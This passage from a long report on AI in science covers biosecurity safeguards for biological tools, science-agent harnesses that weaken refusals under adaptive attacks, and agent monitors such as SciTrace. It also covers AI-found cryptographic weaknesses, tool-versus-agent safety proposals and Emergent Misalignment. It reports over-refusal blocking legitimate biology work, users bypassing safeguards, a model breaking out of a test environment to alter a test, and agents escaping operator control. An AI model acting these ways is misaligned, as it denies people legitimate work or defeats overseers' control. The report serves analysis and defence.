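Biological tools also differ greatly in how much they could help an attacker. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises an index of 57 leading tools that RAND, a policy research institute, made with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They rated 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that each case needs a closer look. The other 29 fell into neither group. RAND is now building a version that it can update continuously, because a fixed list soon misses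 new tools. It plans to publish summaries but share the detailed assessments only with trusted governments, since a ranking of the most dangerous tools could help an attacker.

Few developers of biological models report any protection against misuse. Epoch AI, a research group, collected 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found a documented safeguard for only 3.2% of them. The share was 95% among the leading general-purpose language models and 1.4%, or about 17 models, among the rest. One likely reason is that universities build most biological models, while large companies with safety teams build the leading language models.

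Many of these models could do little harm, which makes the 1.4% figure less alarming. The figure may also be slightly too low. Language models extracted most of the information from papers, and Epoch AI's researchers checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard but not every entry without one, so they may have missed some safeguards. It is more worrying that only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment before release, because this means that for most of them nobody has published a reason to think safeguards were unnecessary.

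### Excluding data, limiting access and screening orders

Developers can leave dangerous data out of training. Some have excluded sequences from viruses that infect people, to make their models less capable of working on those viruses. This can also make the models less useful for developing vaccines and treatments, which requires data about dangerous organisms.

Excluding data also gives weak protection once a model's weights are public. Epoch AI notes that users can train such a model further on the missing kind of data and recover the ability, so it counts safeguards but doesn't treat them as proof that a model is safe. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that coding agents make data filtering less robust, presumably because further training used to require a programmer. It recommends combining several layers of protection.

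Another approach is *managed access*, in which a developer decides who may use a tool and how. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* describes a range of arrangements between full public release and complete secrecy. A university might let anyone use a tool's harmless functions through a website, but require proof of identity and a research purpose for the rest. It can also keep records and cancel accounts. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* reports that some services were offering fairly open use of their models while keeping the weights and data hidden.

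Managed access is still rare. In Epoch AI's collection, only 3.8% of models were available solely through a hosted interface, while 23% had public weights and 46% had public training data. Scientists have good reasons to share weights and data, since other groups need them to repeat and extend the work. Managed access requires them to give up some of that openness, and it protects little if a similar tool is freely available elsewhere.

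Determined users also get around access rules. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people had bypassed its models' biological safeguards and regional restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that Anthropic described these people as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant harm. The case shows that the safeguards had gaps, but not how many malicious users have found them.

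Screening works at a later stage. Laboratories often order DNA from specialist companies, many of which compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This can stop an attacker even if the software that produced the design had no safeguards. It also places little burden on ordinary users, because the company only has to examine further the few orders that look suspicious.

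But checking sequences against a list of known dangers may miss a molecule designed to do the same thing as a listed one with a different sequence. The National Academies warned that existing tools could already design toxins of this kind. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes tests in which upgraded screening programs caught some of the altered sequences. Screening companies therefore have to keep improving their programs as design tools improve.

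Screening in the United States has also been voluntary. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require companies to screen orders and verify customers. NTI reports that some analysts support stronger rules because the bill relies on similarity to known sequences. Their criticism is a reason to improve the screening method, but it doesn't weaken the case for requiring companies to screen.

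### What a general-purpose model changes

Biological tools are hard to use because a user has to choose the right one, prepare the input, fix software errors and interpret the results. General-purpose models can help with all of this, and agents can do some of it themselves. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that language-model agents could carry out the first steps of choosing and operating such tools. That is well short of completing a dangerous project, and the researchers recommend separate tests of what agents can design.

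Agents have made some progress on physical work too. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes an experiment in which a language model from 2025 wrote the control programs for a laboratory robot, which completed a standard procedure correctly in all three runs. A person supplied the instructions and photographs and passed error messages back to the model. The procedure was well documented, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would perform when the instructions are missing or the experiment fails for an unknown reason.

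Expertise matters because it limits how many people could misuse a system. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would try to cause a disaster if they were able to. If 1,000 people have the necessary skill, the expected number of attempts is

1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01

If better tools raise the number of capable people to a million, it becomes 10. An attack goes from unlikely to almost certain, even though the worst possible attack is no worse than before. The figures are invented, and most real attempts would probably fail in the laboratory. Still, this increase in likelihood is why the Belfer Center treats lower barriers as the most immediate risk, and the design of new pathogens as the more severe long-term one. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes between widening access to existing abilities and raising the limit of what experts can do.

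General-purpose models also allow protections that specialist tools lack. A language model can detect from a plain-language request that the user wants to hurt someone. A design tool receives only a technical description, which may be the same whether the user is a vaccine researcher or an attacker. The company that runs the language model can also watch for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

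Even a low rate of mistaken refusals can block a lot of legitimate work, because almost all biological requests are legitimate. Suppose that ten requests in a million are dangerous, and a model refuses 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It will stop nine dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that refusals already disrupt real work, and quotes one bioengineer whose "daily experience is one of frustration". SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a test that scores models both on answering dangerous requests and on refusing harmless ones. If a test included only dangerous requests, a model that refused everything could get a perfect score.

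Verified accounts can reduce the conflict. A company can relax its model's refusals for a known vaccine laboratory and keep them for anonymous users. This moves part of the decision from the model, which can't confirm what users say about themselves, to staff who can.

A language model's safeguards don't automatically extend to the tools it operates. In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied barriers that developers could build into biological tools to stop agents from helping non-experts use them, and found the barriers ineffective against current agents. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that companies must combine protections in the model, the software around it, the tools and the services that make DNA.

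Monitoring an agent is also harder than monitoring a chatbot, because a series of harmless steps can add up to a harmful project. Someone planning a fraud might make three ordinary requests of an agent, first for a list of a bank's employees, then for the usual layout of the bank's emails, and then for a short message about an urgent payment.

*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for science agents that considers the whole series of steps before it allows the next one. It also passes warnings from one stage of a project to the next, so a concern about the original idea is still visible when the agent plans the experiment. The researchers compared it with an earlier system that checked each stage separately, using 240 risky research tasks and 120 tasks involving scientific tools. With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of safe tool use was 45.5% without protection,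 81.2% with the earlier system and 94.7% with the new one. Across the experiments, the new monitor caught 78.8% of the dangerous sequences of steps that single-step checks had missed.

These results come from older models. The monitor also used the same language model as the agent it was watching, so both could miss the same risks. The remaining 5% or so of unsafe tool use would be a serious problem if even a few of those cases could cause a disaster.

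### Do science agents keep their model's refusals?

Developers often build a science agent by giving an existing language model a *harness*, which is software that supplies instructions, tools and a series of steps to follow. They don't change the model's weights, so they might expect it to refuse the same requests as before. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested this in October with five harnesses and four of OpenAI's GPT models.

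The researchers sent 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more harmful to the model alone and to the same model inside each harness. For the plain version of each request, they took three answers and counted a failure if any was harmful. They also ran an adaptive attack, in which a program keeps rewording the request based on the model's earlier answers.

| Model | Plain requests: change in failures inside a harness | Adaptive attack: failures of the model alone | Adaptive attack: failures inside a harness |
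|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to +70 points | 56% | 36% to 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 to +46 points | 2% | 38% to 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −2 to +18 points | 10% | 28% to 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | −2 to 0 points | 2% | 8% to 30% |

Each range covers the five harnesses. The largest change was in GPT-5.2's failure rate on plain requests, which use no tricks in their wording. One harness raised it from 2% to 72%, while another left it at 2%. A harness therefore doesn't necessarily weaken a model's refusals, and in one case a harness reduced the success of the adaptive attack by 20 points.

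GPT-6 Luna did much better than the older models. No harness increased its failures on plain requests, which suggests that better training can make a model keep refusing when its setting changes. But under the adaptive attack, all five harnesses made it less safe. A company that had tested only the model without a harness would have seen a failure rate of 2% and might have released an agent with a rate of 30%.

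The plain-request figures overstate how often a single attempt would work. If every request had the same chance of success and the three answers were independent, a 72% chance of at least one harmful answer would mean about a 35% chance for each answer (1 − 0.28^(1/3)). This doesn't affect the comparison much, because the researchers counted the model's own failures the same way.

A more serious limit is that another language model, GPT-5.5, judged whether the answers were harmful. No chemist checked whether they would work, so some of the answers judged harmful may have been confident but wrong. But a model's inability to give working answers is a poor safeguard, because it disappears as models improve. The study also covers only one field of science, and the researchers ran the adaptive attack once for each combination. They don't yet know which part of a harness causes the change. It could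 be the added instructions, the tools or the repeated calls to the model.

Developers should test the finished agent, and test it again after any change to the model, instructions or tools. Most narrow predictors don't need this kind of test because they have no refusal behavior that such a change could weaken.

### A discovery that weakens encryption

People can also misuse a correct scientific result that nobody produced for a bad purpose. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two enormous prime numbers, but recovering the primes from the product can take far longer than anyone could wait. A faster method for solving such a problem would be a mathematical discovery that people could also use to read private messages.

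Anthropic had already published two advances of this kind in July 2026. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes a much stronger attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, so the company could publish the details without putting anyone at risk.

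More serious findings followed. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a programmer can't remove them by correcting a line of code. The companies reported them to the US government and say the public faces no immediate threat.

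The remedy is to move to *post-quantum* cryptography, which mathematicians developed to resist future quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics, and the new weaknesses don't affect the US standards for it. On 2 December, the National Security Agency urged the operators of national security systems to speed up this move. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency also wanted them to build systems that let them switch encryption methods quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

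Several features that make AI science trustworthy make this discovery more dangerous. The goal is exact and anyone can test an attack by trying it, so a thief who obtained the method could confirm that it was real as easily as its discoverers did. No one can withdraw a mathematical idea after it spreads. The two companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their models, including models that only their own staff use, to prevent them from helping develop new attacks on common forms of encryption.

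*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports keeping dangerous findings private while defenders prepare, but opposes a pause for two reasons. People trust a method of encryption because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and AI makes those tests stronger. Goldwasser also doubts that a few laboratories or a single country could keep such discoveries to themselves, so a pause by legitimate researchers wouldn't stop their adversaries.

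Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite the argument in their statement, want to continue their own research. The argument can still be judged on its merits. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence that others could too, although both had unusually strong models.

Whether an early discovery protects users depends on timing and secrecy. Suppose defenders need 12 months to replace a weak encryption method, and an adversary will discover the weakness in 18 months. If a friendly laboratory finds it today and keeps it secret, the replacement will be ready six months early. If that laboratory slows down and finds it a year from now, users will be exposed for six months. This supports Goldwasser, but only if the secret holds. If someone steals the finding after three months, users will be exposed for nine months,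 three months longer than if the laboratory had waited. And an adversary who has stored encrypted messages could still read the old ones after every system has moved to the new method.

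## Can a scientific system become much more capable and stay narrow?

AlphaFold 3 handles more kinds of molecule than AlphaFold 2, and IsoDDE is more accurate on unfamiliar ones, but all three still take a description of molecules and return predictions about them. People also want AI to develop new drugs and cures for cancer, and it isn't obvious that a system could become good enough at that work while staying as narrow as AlphaFold.

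Several researchers have argued that a scientific system could become much more capable and stay narrow. They disagree about what has to stay narrow: how its answers are used, how large its tasks are, which subjects it learns about, or what its training rewards.

### Tools and services

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a charity concerned with the dangers of AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. A tool works out which action would score highest on some measure and shows the result to a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, ask for another or ignore it.

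In nearly all the software Karnofsky knew, programmers could separate the calculation from the action. A very intelligent system could therefore also run as a tool. It would have no reason to trick its user, because nothing in the program would depend on whether the user accepted its advice. If it needed more data, it could tell people what to collect instead of collecting it itself.

This design's safety comes from leaving out one instruction, but developers can easily put it back, as they do when they turn a chatbot into an agent.

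*Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool's own advice may also lead people to turn it into an agent. Suppose a company asks a planning tool for the cheapest way to run a warehouse with its existing resources. The tool is one of those resources, and it may order stock faster and more cheaply than any employee. The best plan may then be to connect the tool to the ordering system. If a manager follows this advice, the tool becomes an agent, even though the advice was honest.

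In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, proposed limiting the task each AI system performs. He expected general ability to come from a large collection of these narrow services, including some that develop new services. If a hospital needed a program to read a new kind of scan, the development services would build and test it. The finished program would read scans but wouldn't contain the systems that built it.

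Drexler's services can have broad knowledge. A translation program might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its job ends when it has translated the text. Training that rewards quality and efficiency discourages computation that doesn't help with the translation. On this view, a system could understand the world in detail without making plans for it, so developers wouldn't have to limit its knowledge.

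Drexler's forecast has held up less well than the distinction behind it. One language model now translates, summarises and writes programs, and companies sell general agents, which Drexler thought would offer no compelling value. But a model that translates a page and stops is still doing a bounded job, however broad its knowledge. Drexler also warned that services could help bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent, and said researchers needed to study when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

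### Keeping people out of the training data

Other proposals do rely on a system's ignorance, specifically its ignorance of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine that an AI system designs a city's transport network and the design looks good to the people who inspect it. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, the design most likely looks good because it is good. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may have found a bad design that looks good.

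Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose half of a system's designs are bad, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 5% of the bad ones, about 95% of the approved designs will be good:

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025) = 95%

If knowledge of the inspectors lets the system get half of its bad designs approved, the figure falls to 64%, even though the inspectors are just as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with an exam, which measures knowledge less well once students have studied past papers.

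Their other main concern is accidents. A programming error in a system that models only crystals would probably produce a wrong answer about crystals, but the same error in a system that models people well could produce manipulation. This is because choosing a message to influence someone mostly requires predicting how they will respond to it.

Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a concrete proposal, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. A model that knew little about people would be worse at tricking them. Hubinger adds that this ignorance might make the model less likely to become an agent, since modelling an agent is a step towards behaving like one.

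Hubinger acknowledged two weaknesses of STEM AI. A model that considers only its own technical problems might still create another model that considers more than that. A STEM AI also could not help with alignment research, because that requires thinking about people, so it might give the world powerful new technology, including better ways to build AI, without making that AI any safer.

Removing information about people from the data is also hard. A transport network serves passengers, so even the description of the task contains information about them. Kumar and Garrabrant note that abstract puzzles also reveal something about whoever wrote them. Protein coordinates reveal very little about people, which is one reason AlphaFold fits this proposal well. A model trained on biology papers fits it badly, because the papers contain their authors' arguments, ambitions and mistakes.

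### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The organisation is designing the Scientist AI, a system that would know about every subject, including people. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the ways a system can act. LawZero wants its system to have as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two.

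Ordinary language models are a poor starting point, because learning to predict human writing also teaches them to imitate people who want things. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing both the data and the training.

Suppose a landlord advertises a flat as quiet. A language model learns to write sentences like that one. The Scientist AI's data would record that a landlord made this claim in an advertisement on a certain date. "The flat is quiet" would be a separate statement, whose truth the system would have to estimate. Bengio and colleagues call this *contextualisation*. The trained network, called the Predictor, takes a statement and some background information and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from combining initial assumptions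 with all the evidence in the data.

The training also has to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that developers never adjust the Predictor according to what happened after someone used its answers. For example, if a program forecasts bank failures, a published warning can frighten customers into withdrawing their money and cause the failure. If developers rewarded the program for published forecasts that came true, they would encourage alarming ones. Training on a fixed set of past records avoids this problem because the program's predictions can't change the records.

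Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If this took 40 particular errors, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 40 would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But real errors aren't independent, since one fault in a network could cause all of them. The result therefore depends on assuming that training doesn't favour such a fault. Removing rewards for consequences takes away one obvious cause of such faults, but only experiments can show whether other causes remain.

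The mathematics is more developed than the engineering. Bengio and colleagues set out what contextualisation must achieve but give no finished method for achieving it. Their safety argument also does not cover misuse, or unintentional errors caused by too little data or computing power. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's main components at scale.

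### Why agents may win customers

Even if tools can be both safe and intelligent, people may choose agents. The essayist Gwern gives an economic reason and a technical one in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

The economic reason is that people are slow. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the process. In financial trading, that delay would be ruinous. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players chose among moves suggested by engines. From about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes that the opposing engine could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

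This argument is weaker in much of science. Suppose each round of drug research takes 30 days in the laboratory and one day for a scientist to choose the next experiment. Replacing the scientist would shorten the round by only 3%. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes an arrangement that suits this pace, where AI keeps reviewing hypotheses against new results and scientists decide which experiments to pursue. But if an automated laboratory cut the 30 days to one, the scientist's decision would take half the round, and the pressure to replace the scientist would be much greater.

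Gwern argues on technical grounds that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its own examples learns more from each one, much as a student learns more by asking about whatever is confusing. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, and Gwern credits the later self-play with raising it from professional to superhuman level. Similarly, a robot arm moving at random almost never grips an object, so a program that only studies records of random movements has almost no successes to learn from. An agent controlling the arm can try a movement, notice that it nearly worked and adjust.

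This is a good argument against systems that only study fixed data, but a weaker one against narrow systems. All of AlphaGo's actions took place on a Go board. AlphaZero learned entirely by acting, and it can still only play its game. Staying narrow is harder in fields where the most informative actions are in the outside world, such as running an experiment, searching the internet or buying equipment.

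*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples are language models, including one that broke out of a test environment to repair a faulty test. The claim fits models trained with rewards for finishing long, open-ended tasks. Protein predictors don't support it, since they have become far more effective and still only make predictions.

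### Medicine and the larger world

The institute that Karnofsky criticised, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants an international halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* considers whether an international project could safely train an AI on medicine alone. MIRI doubts that such a system would stay narrow, because "the facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world".

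Suppose patients in a drug trial often miss their tablets at weekends and leave the trial after reading frightening news. A model can ignore this and still predict the results roughly, but to predict them more accurately it has to represent weekends, news and fear, even though nobody set out to teach it about them. MIRI expects a system that keeps improving at medicine to become generally more intelligent, and eventually to reason about the people who might switch it off. Someone can accept that AlphaFold doesn't need a model of itself and still expect a much better medical system to acquire one.

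MIRI thinks some subjects would make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would:

- computer programming and computer science
- AI research
- human psychology, and predicting what individual people will do
- game theory, which helps a system reason about conflicts
- decision theory, which helps it reason about its own goals and their long-term implications

MIRI presents the list as a guess and doesn't rank the items. Developers train leading language models on all of these subjects, and deliberately train them to be good at the first two.

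MIRI would not train even a biology-only model on biology papers, because the papers mention the wider world and reveal how their authors think. It suggests having a weak AI translate them into a language that can express only medical facts, then training a new model on the translations. This resembles LawZero's contextualisation, since both process human writing before a powerful model learns from it. But LawZero would keep and label the information about authors that MIRI would remove.

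MIRI concedes that developers might be able to push such a system quite far before it showed any warning sign of the kind that language models already showed in 2024. They might even get cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing first. MIRI still opposes the project. It would want the developers to stop at the first sign, and says it would trust no more than about ten people to run it.

How soon the argument applies depends on the task. The best predictions of a single protein's shape are already close to the limit set by experimental uncertainty, and a system can reach that limit without learning about hospitals, newspapers or the rest of the larger world. Curing a disease has no such limit, because success also depends on trials, doctors and patients. MIRI does not measure how much general reasoning comes with a given level of medical skill, so its claim that developers "can't keep pushing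 forever" is compatible with either a long or a short period of useful progress.

### Two experiments on spillover

Learning about proteins can make a model better at other tasks. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (September 2026), Liu, Shi and colleagues described a method called Fold2Reason. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose language model, extra training on 1,000 proteins with known structures. A program used each structure to produce 12 questions with exact answers, such as whether two residues touch. The full method also trained the model's internal signals to carry information about the protein's three-dimensional shape.

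The team then removed everything to do with proteins and tested the model on ten benchmarks covering spatial puzzles, graphs, science and general reasoning. Its average score rose from 45.09% to 48.33%, with gains on all ten. The largest gain was 6.83 points, on hard questions about networks of connected points. One of the ten benchmarks was the team's own, but the average gain on the other nine was almost the same.

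Any extra training might have helped, so the team ran three controls. One kept the protein questions but took the answers from a random shape the model never saw. Another taught the model only to copy answer codes, and the third gave it answers that belonged to other proteins.

| Model | Extra training | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Full method | +3.23 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Protein questions only | +3.22 |
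| Qwen3.5-9B | Answers from a random shape | +0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Copying answer codes | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Answers from other proteins | −0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Protein questions only | +5.41 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Protein questions only | +1.53 |
| Gemma-4-12B-IT | Protein questions only | +0.07 |

Correct answers about real proteins clearly mattered. But Google's Gemma model did not improve, so the effect doesn't hold for all language models. More proteins didn't always help either, since in a separate series of runs the gain peaked at 3.70 points with 2,000 proteins and fell to 3.02 with 4,000. Liu and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether the model learned new ways of reasoning, used its existing abilities more reliably, or partly just got better at giving answers in the expected form.

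This result doesn't show that a model trained only on proteins would become general, although it looks like support for MIRI. Qwen could already read, reason about graphs and answer science questions before it saw any of these proteins, while AlphaFold couldn't read the benchmark questions. The extra training adjusted abilities that Qwen had learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

The model also never became good at folding. It scored about 17 out of 100 on a standard measure of overall shape, where scores above 50 usually mean the general fold is right. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens to a system as its narrow skill becomes very high. A more direct test would be to train networks on proteins alone, to increasing levels of skill, and measure how quickly each one learns an unrelated task.

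Bad behaviour can spread in a similar way. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning them. They then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice.

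Insecure code alone did not cause this. In one control, users in the examples said they needed the same code for a computer security class, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. The effect seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's character. Later work fits this explanation. Other researchers got the same effect with bad medical advice, and a team at OpenAI found internal signals associated with a "toxic persona" that became more active in the misaligned models. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore alignment.

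A language model can take on a malicious character because its training text describes so many of them. The finding is therefore a practical warning about scientific systems built from language models. It doesn't suggest that AlphaFold might turn hostile if someone gave it bad data, because a network trained from scratch on protein coordinates has no characters to take on. A company can make a "biology model" by giving a general-purpose model some extra training on biology. The result may answer only biological questions in demonstrations, but it still has everything the original model learned about people, computers and deception. To know whether a scientific system is narrow, one has to look at all of its training, not just the last stage.

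### Where specialists still lead

If general-purpose models overtook specialized ones at every scientific task, people would have little reason to build narrow systems. So far, general-purpose models have overtaken specialized ones in mathematics but not in weather forecasting or protein structure prediction.

In 2024, two specialist DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This was a silver-medal score. AlphaProof had learned in much the same way as AlphaZero and wrote its proofs in the formal language Lean. A year later, language models from OpenAI and DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems in ordinary language and reached the gold-medal standard.

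General-purpose models then moved on to research. In February 2026, mathematicians from more than half a dozen universities set a test called First Proof, with ten research-level problems whose solutions only the proposers knew. OpenAI reported solving six (Anthropic, 2026). That result already looks modest compared with the Yang–Mills proof OpenAI released in October.

For protein structure, by contrast, specialist programs are far more accurate than general-purpose models. Liu and colleagues asked general-purpose models to write out the coordinates of 334 proteins directly. The original Qwen model scored under 5 out of 100 for overall shape. Fold2Reason scored 17, and none of the four other general-purpose systems did better.

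Weather forecasting is even less suited to a language model. One GraphCast snapshot contains about 236 million numbers. A language model that wrote 100 numbers a second would need about 27 days to write a forecast for six hours ahead.

Mathematics is easier to express in text than biomedicine, and checking a solution often takes almost no effort. Zitnik points out that each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A general-purpose model can therefore make millions of attempts at mathematics problems and learn from each one, which it can't do with experiments on mice.

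These differences will probably last longer in weather forecasting than in biology as a whole, because there is little to gain from having a language model generate a weather map. But choosing a drug target requires reading papers, weighing conflicting evidence and planning experiments, and AlphaFold does none of that. For such work, the likely competitor to a specialist model is a general agent that uses the specialist model as one of its tools.

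### When an agent uses a specialist

Suppose a company asks an agent to find a molecule that blocks a harmful protein. The agent reads the literature, runs AlphaFold 3 on a thousand candidates, picks the best ten and orders them from a supplier. AlphaFold 3 works just as it would for a human chemist, and it is still narrow. But the agent can spend money, send messages and change files, and it decides what to do with each prediction. Whether the arrangement is safe depends mainly on the agent's training, permissions and supervision, and AlphaFold's good record is not evidence about any of these.

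In Karnofsky's terms, the specialist is still a tool, but an agent now reads its answers instead of a person. A chemist might notice that a predicted molecule is absurd or that the project has taken a worrying turn, and now the agent has to notice these things. The specialist also makes the agent more capable, so adding a harmless component can make the whole system more dangerous.

People can combine systems without giving up these decisions. Aguirre hopes to join powerful tools into larger systems that people still oversee, and Zitnik's plan has scientists choose the experiments. Both require people with the time and knowledge to make a real choice, and a scientist who approves 500 suggestions a day is unlikely to be examining them.

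LawZero's proposal puts the narrow component in charge of permission. An agent would suggest an action, and the Predictor would estimate the chance of harm with and without it. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. Bengio and colleagues compare the two chances using log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The guardrail blocks the action if

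log-odds(harm with the action) − log-odds(harm without it) > α

where α is a limit that the operators choose. If the patch would raise the chance of a serious failure from 1% to 2%, the difference is 0.70. If it would raise the chance to 1.1%, the difference is 0.10. With α set at 0.5, the guardrail would block the first patch and allow the second.

This use of a predictor is promising because the predictor doesn't need to be able to act, and the agent can't argue with a number the way a debater can persuade a judge. But Bengio and colleagues offer guarantees only for the Predictor, not for an agent built around it, and a badly chosen risk limit could allow a lot of harm. If each of 1,000 permitted actions added an independent 0.1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. The guardrail would therefore have to assess the agent's whole plan as well as each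 step. *AI Safety* also recommends other checks that are at least partly independent of the Predictor, since they might catch a danger it underestimates.

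## What have the public and lawmakers concluded from these successes?

In September 2026, a sponsor and an opponent of a ban on superintelligent AI both spoke of "medical breakthroughs". Representative Greg Casar, who had just introduced the ban with Senator Bernie Sanders, said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited by what AI might do for medicine, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The president of ITIF, a Washington technology policy institute, used the same phrase in a statement calling a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake".

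### Cures as an argument for both sides

ITIF argues that the benefits of advanced AI are already tangible, while many of the most dire risks remain speculative. The statement doesn't mention AlphaFold or any other system, but protein structures and weather forecasts are among the clearest benefits so far. Its argument holds only if medicine depends on the kind of system the bill would ban. The bill mainly targets AI that matches or exceeds people across many kinds of task, and AlphaFold performs only one.

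This premise matters a lot, as some invented numbers show. Suppose specialised and very general systems together would lead to 14 new treatments in a decade. If specialised systems alone would lead to 10, banning the general ones would mean four fewer treatments. If specialised systems alone would lead to only two, the ban would mean 12 fewer. A list of what AI has already done for medicine doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because most of the systems on it would still be legal.

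ITIF also argues that China would carry on if the United States stopped. That objection applies to any limit that one country adopts alone, regardless of what AlphaFold has achieved. As for speculative risks, agents did escape their operators' control in the break-ins of 2026. But the break-ins caused limited damage, and the catastrophes that Sanders and Casar fear are still predictions.

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised AlphaFold as a revolutionary breakthrough but thought biologists would underestimate AI if they saw it only as a way to analyse data. The essay instead describes a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs laboratory work and invents new methods. Amodei predicted that such systems could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, even allowing for the slowness of experiments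 and clinical trials.

This is a better argument than just pointing to AlphaFold, because it explains why a general system might do what a specialised one can't. But a virtual biologist would need money, laboratory equipment and long periods of independent work. It could then act in the world in ways AlphaFold can't, so anyone who accepts Amodei's reason for building it can't also rely on AlphaFold's safety record to show that it would be safe.

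Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, drew the opposite lesson from AlphaFold in a 2025 New York Times essay. He argued that technology companies were putting too much into general-purpose AI and should build more specialised tools for fields such as science and medicine. Anthony Aguirre's case for powerful tools under human control, described at the start, is similar.

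Their argument also has a gap, because they assume that many important problems resemble protein structure prediction. A researcher trying to find out why a drug works in mice but not in people has no equivalent of the measured structures used to train AlphaFold or the CASP contest used to test it. People also choose AlphaFold as their example because it worked. An estimate of what specialised systems will achieve should also count the disappointing ones, which newspaper essays rarely cover.

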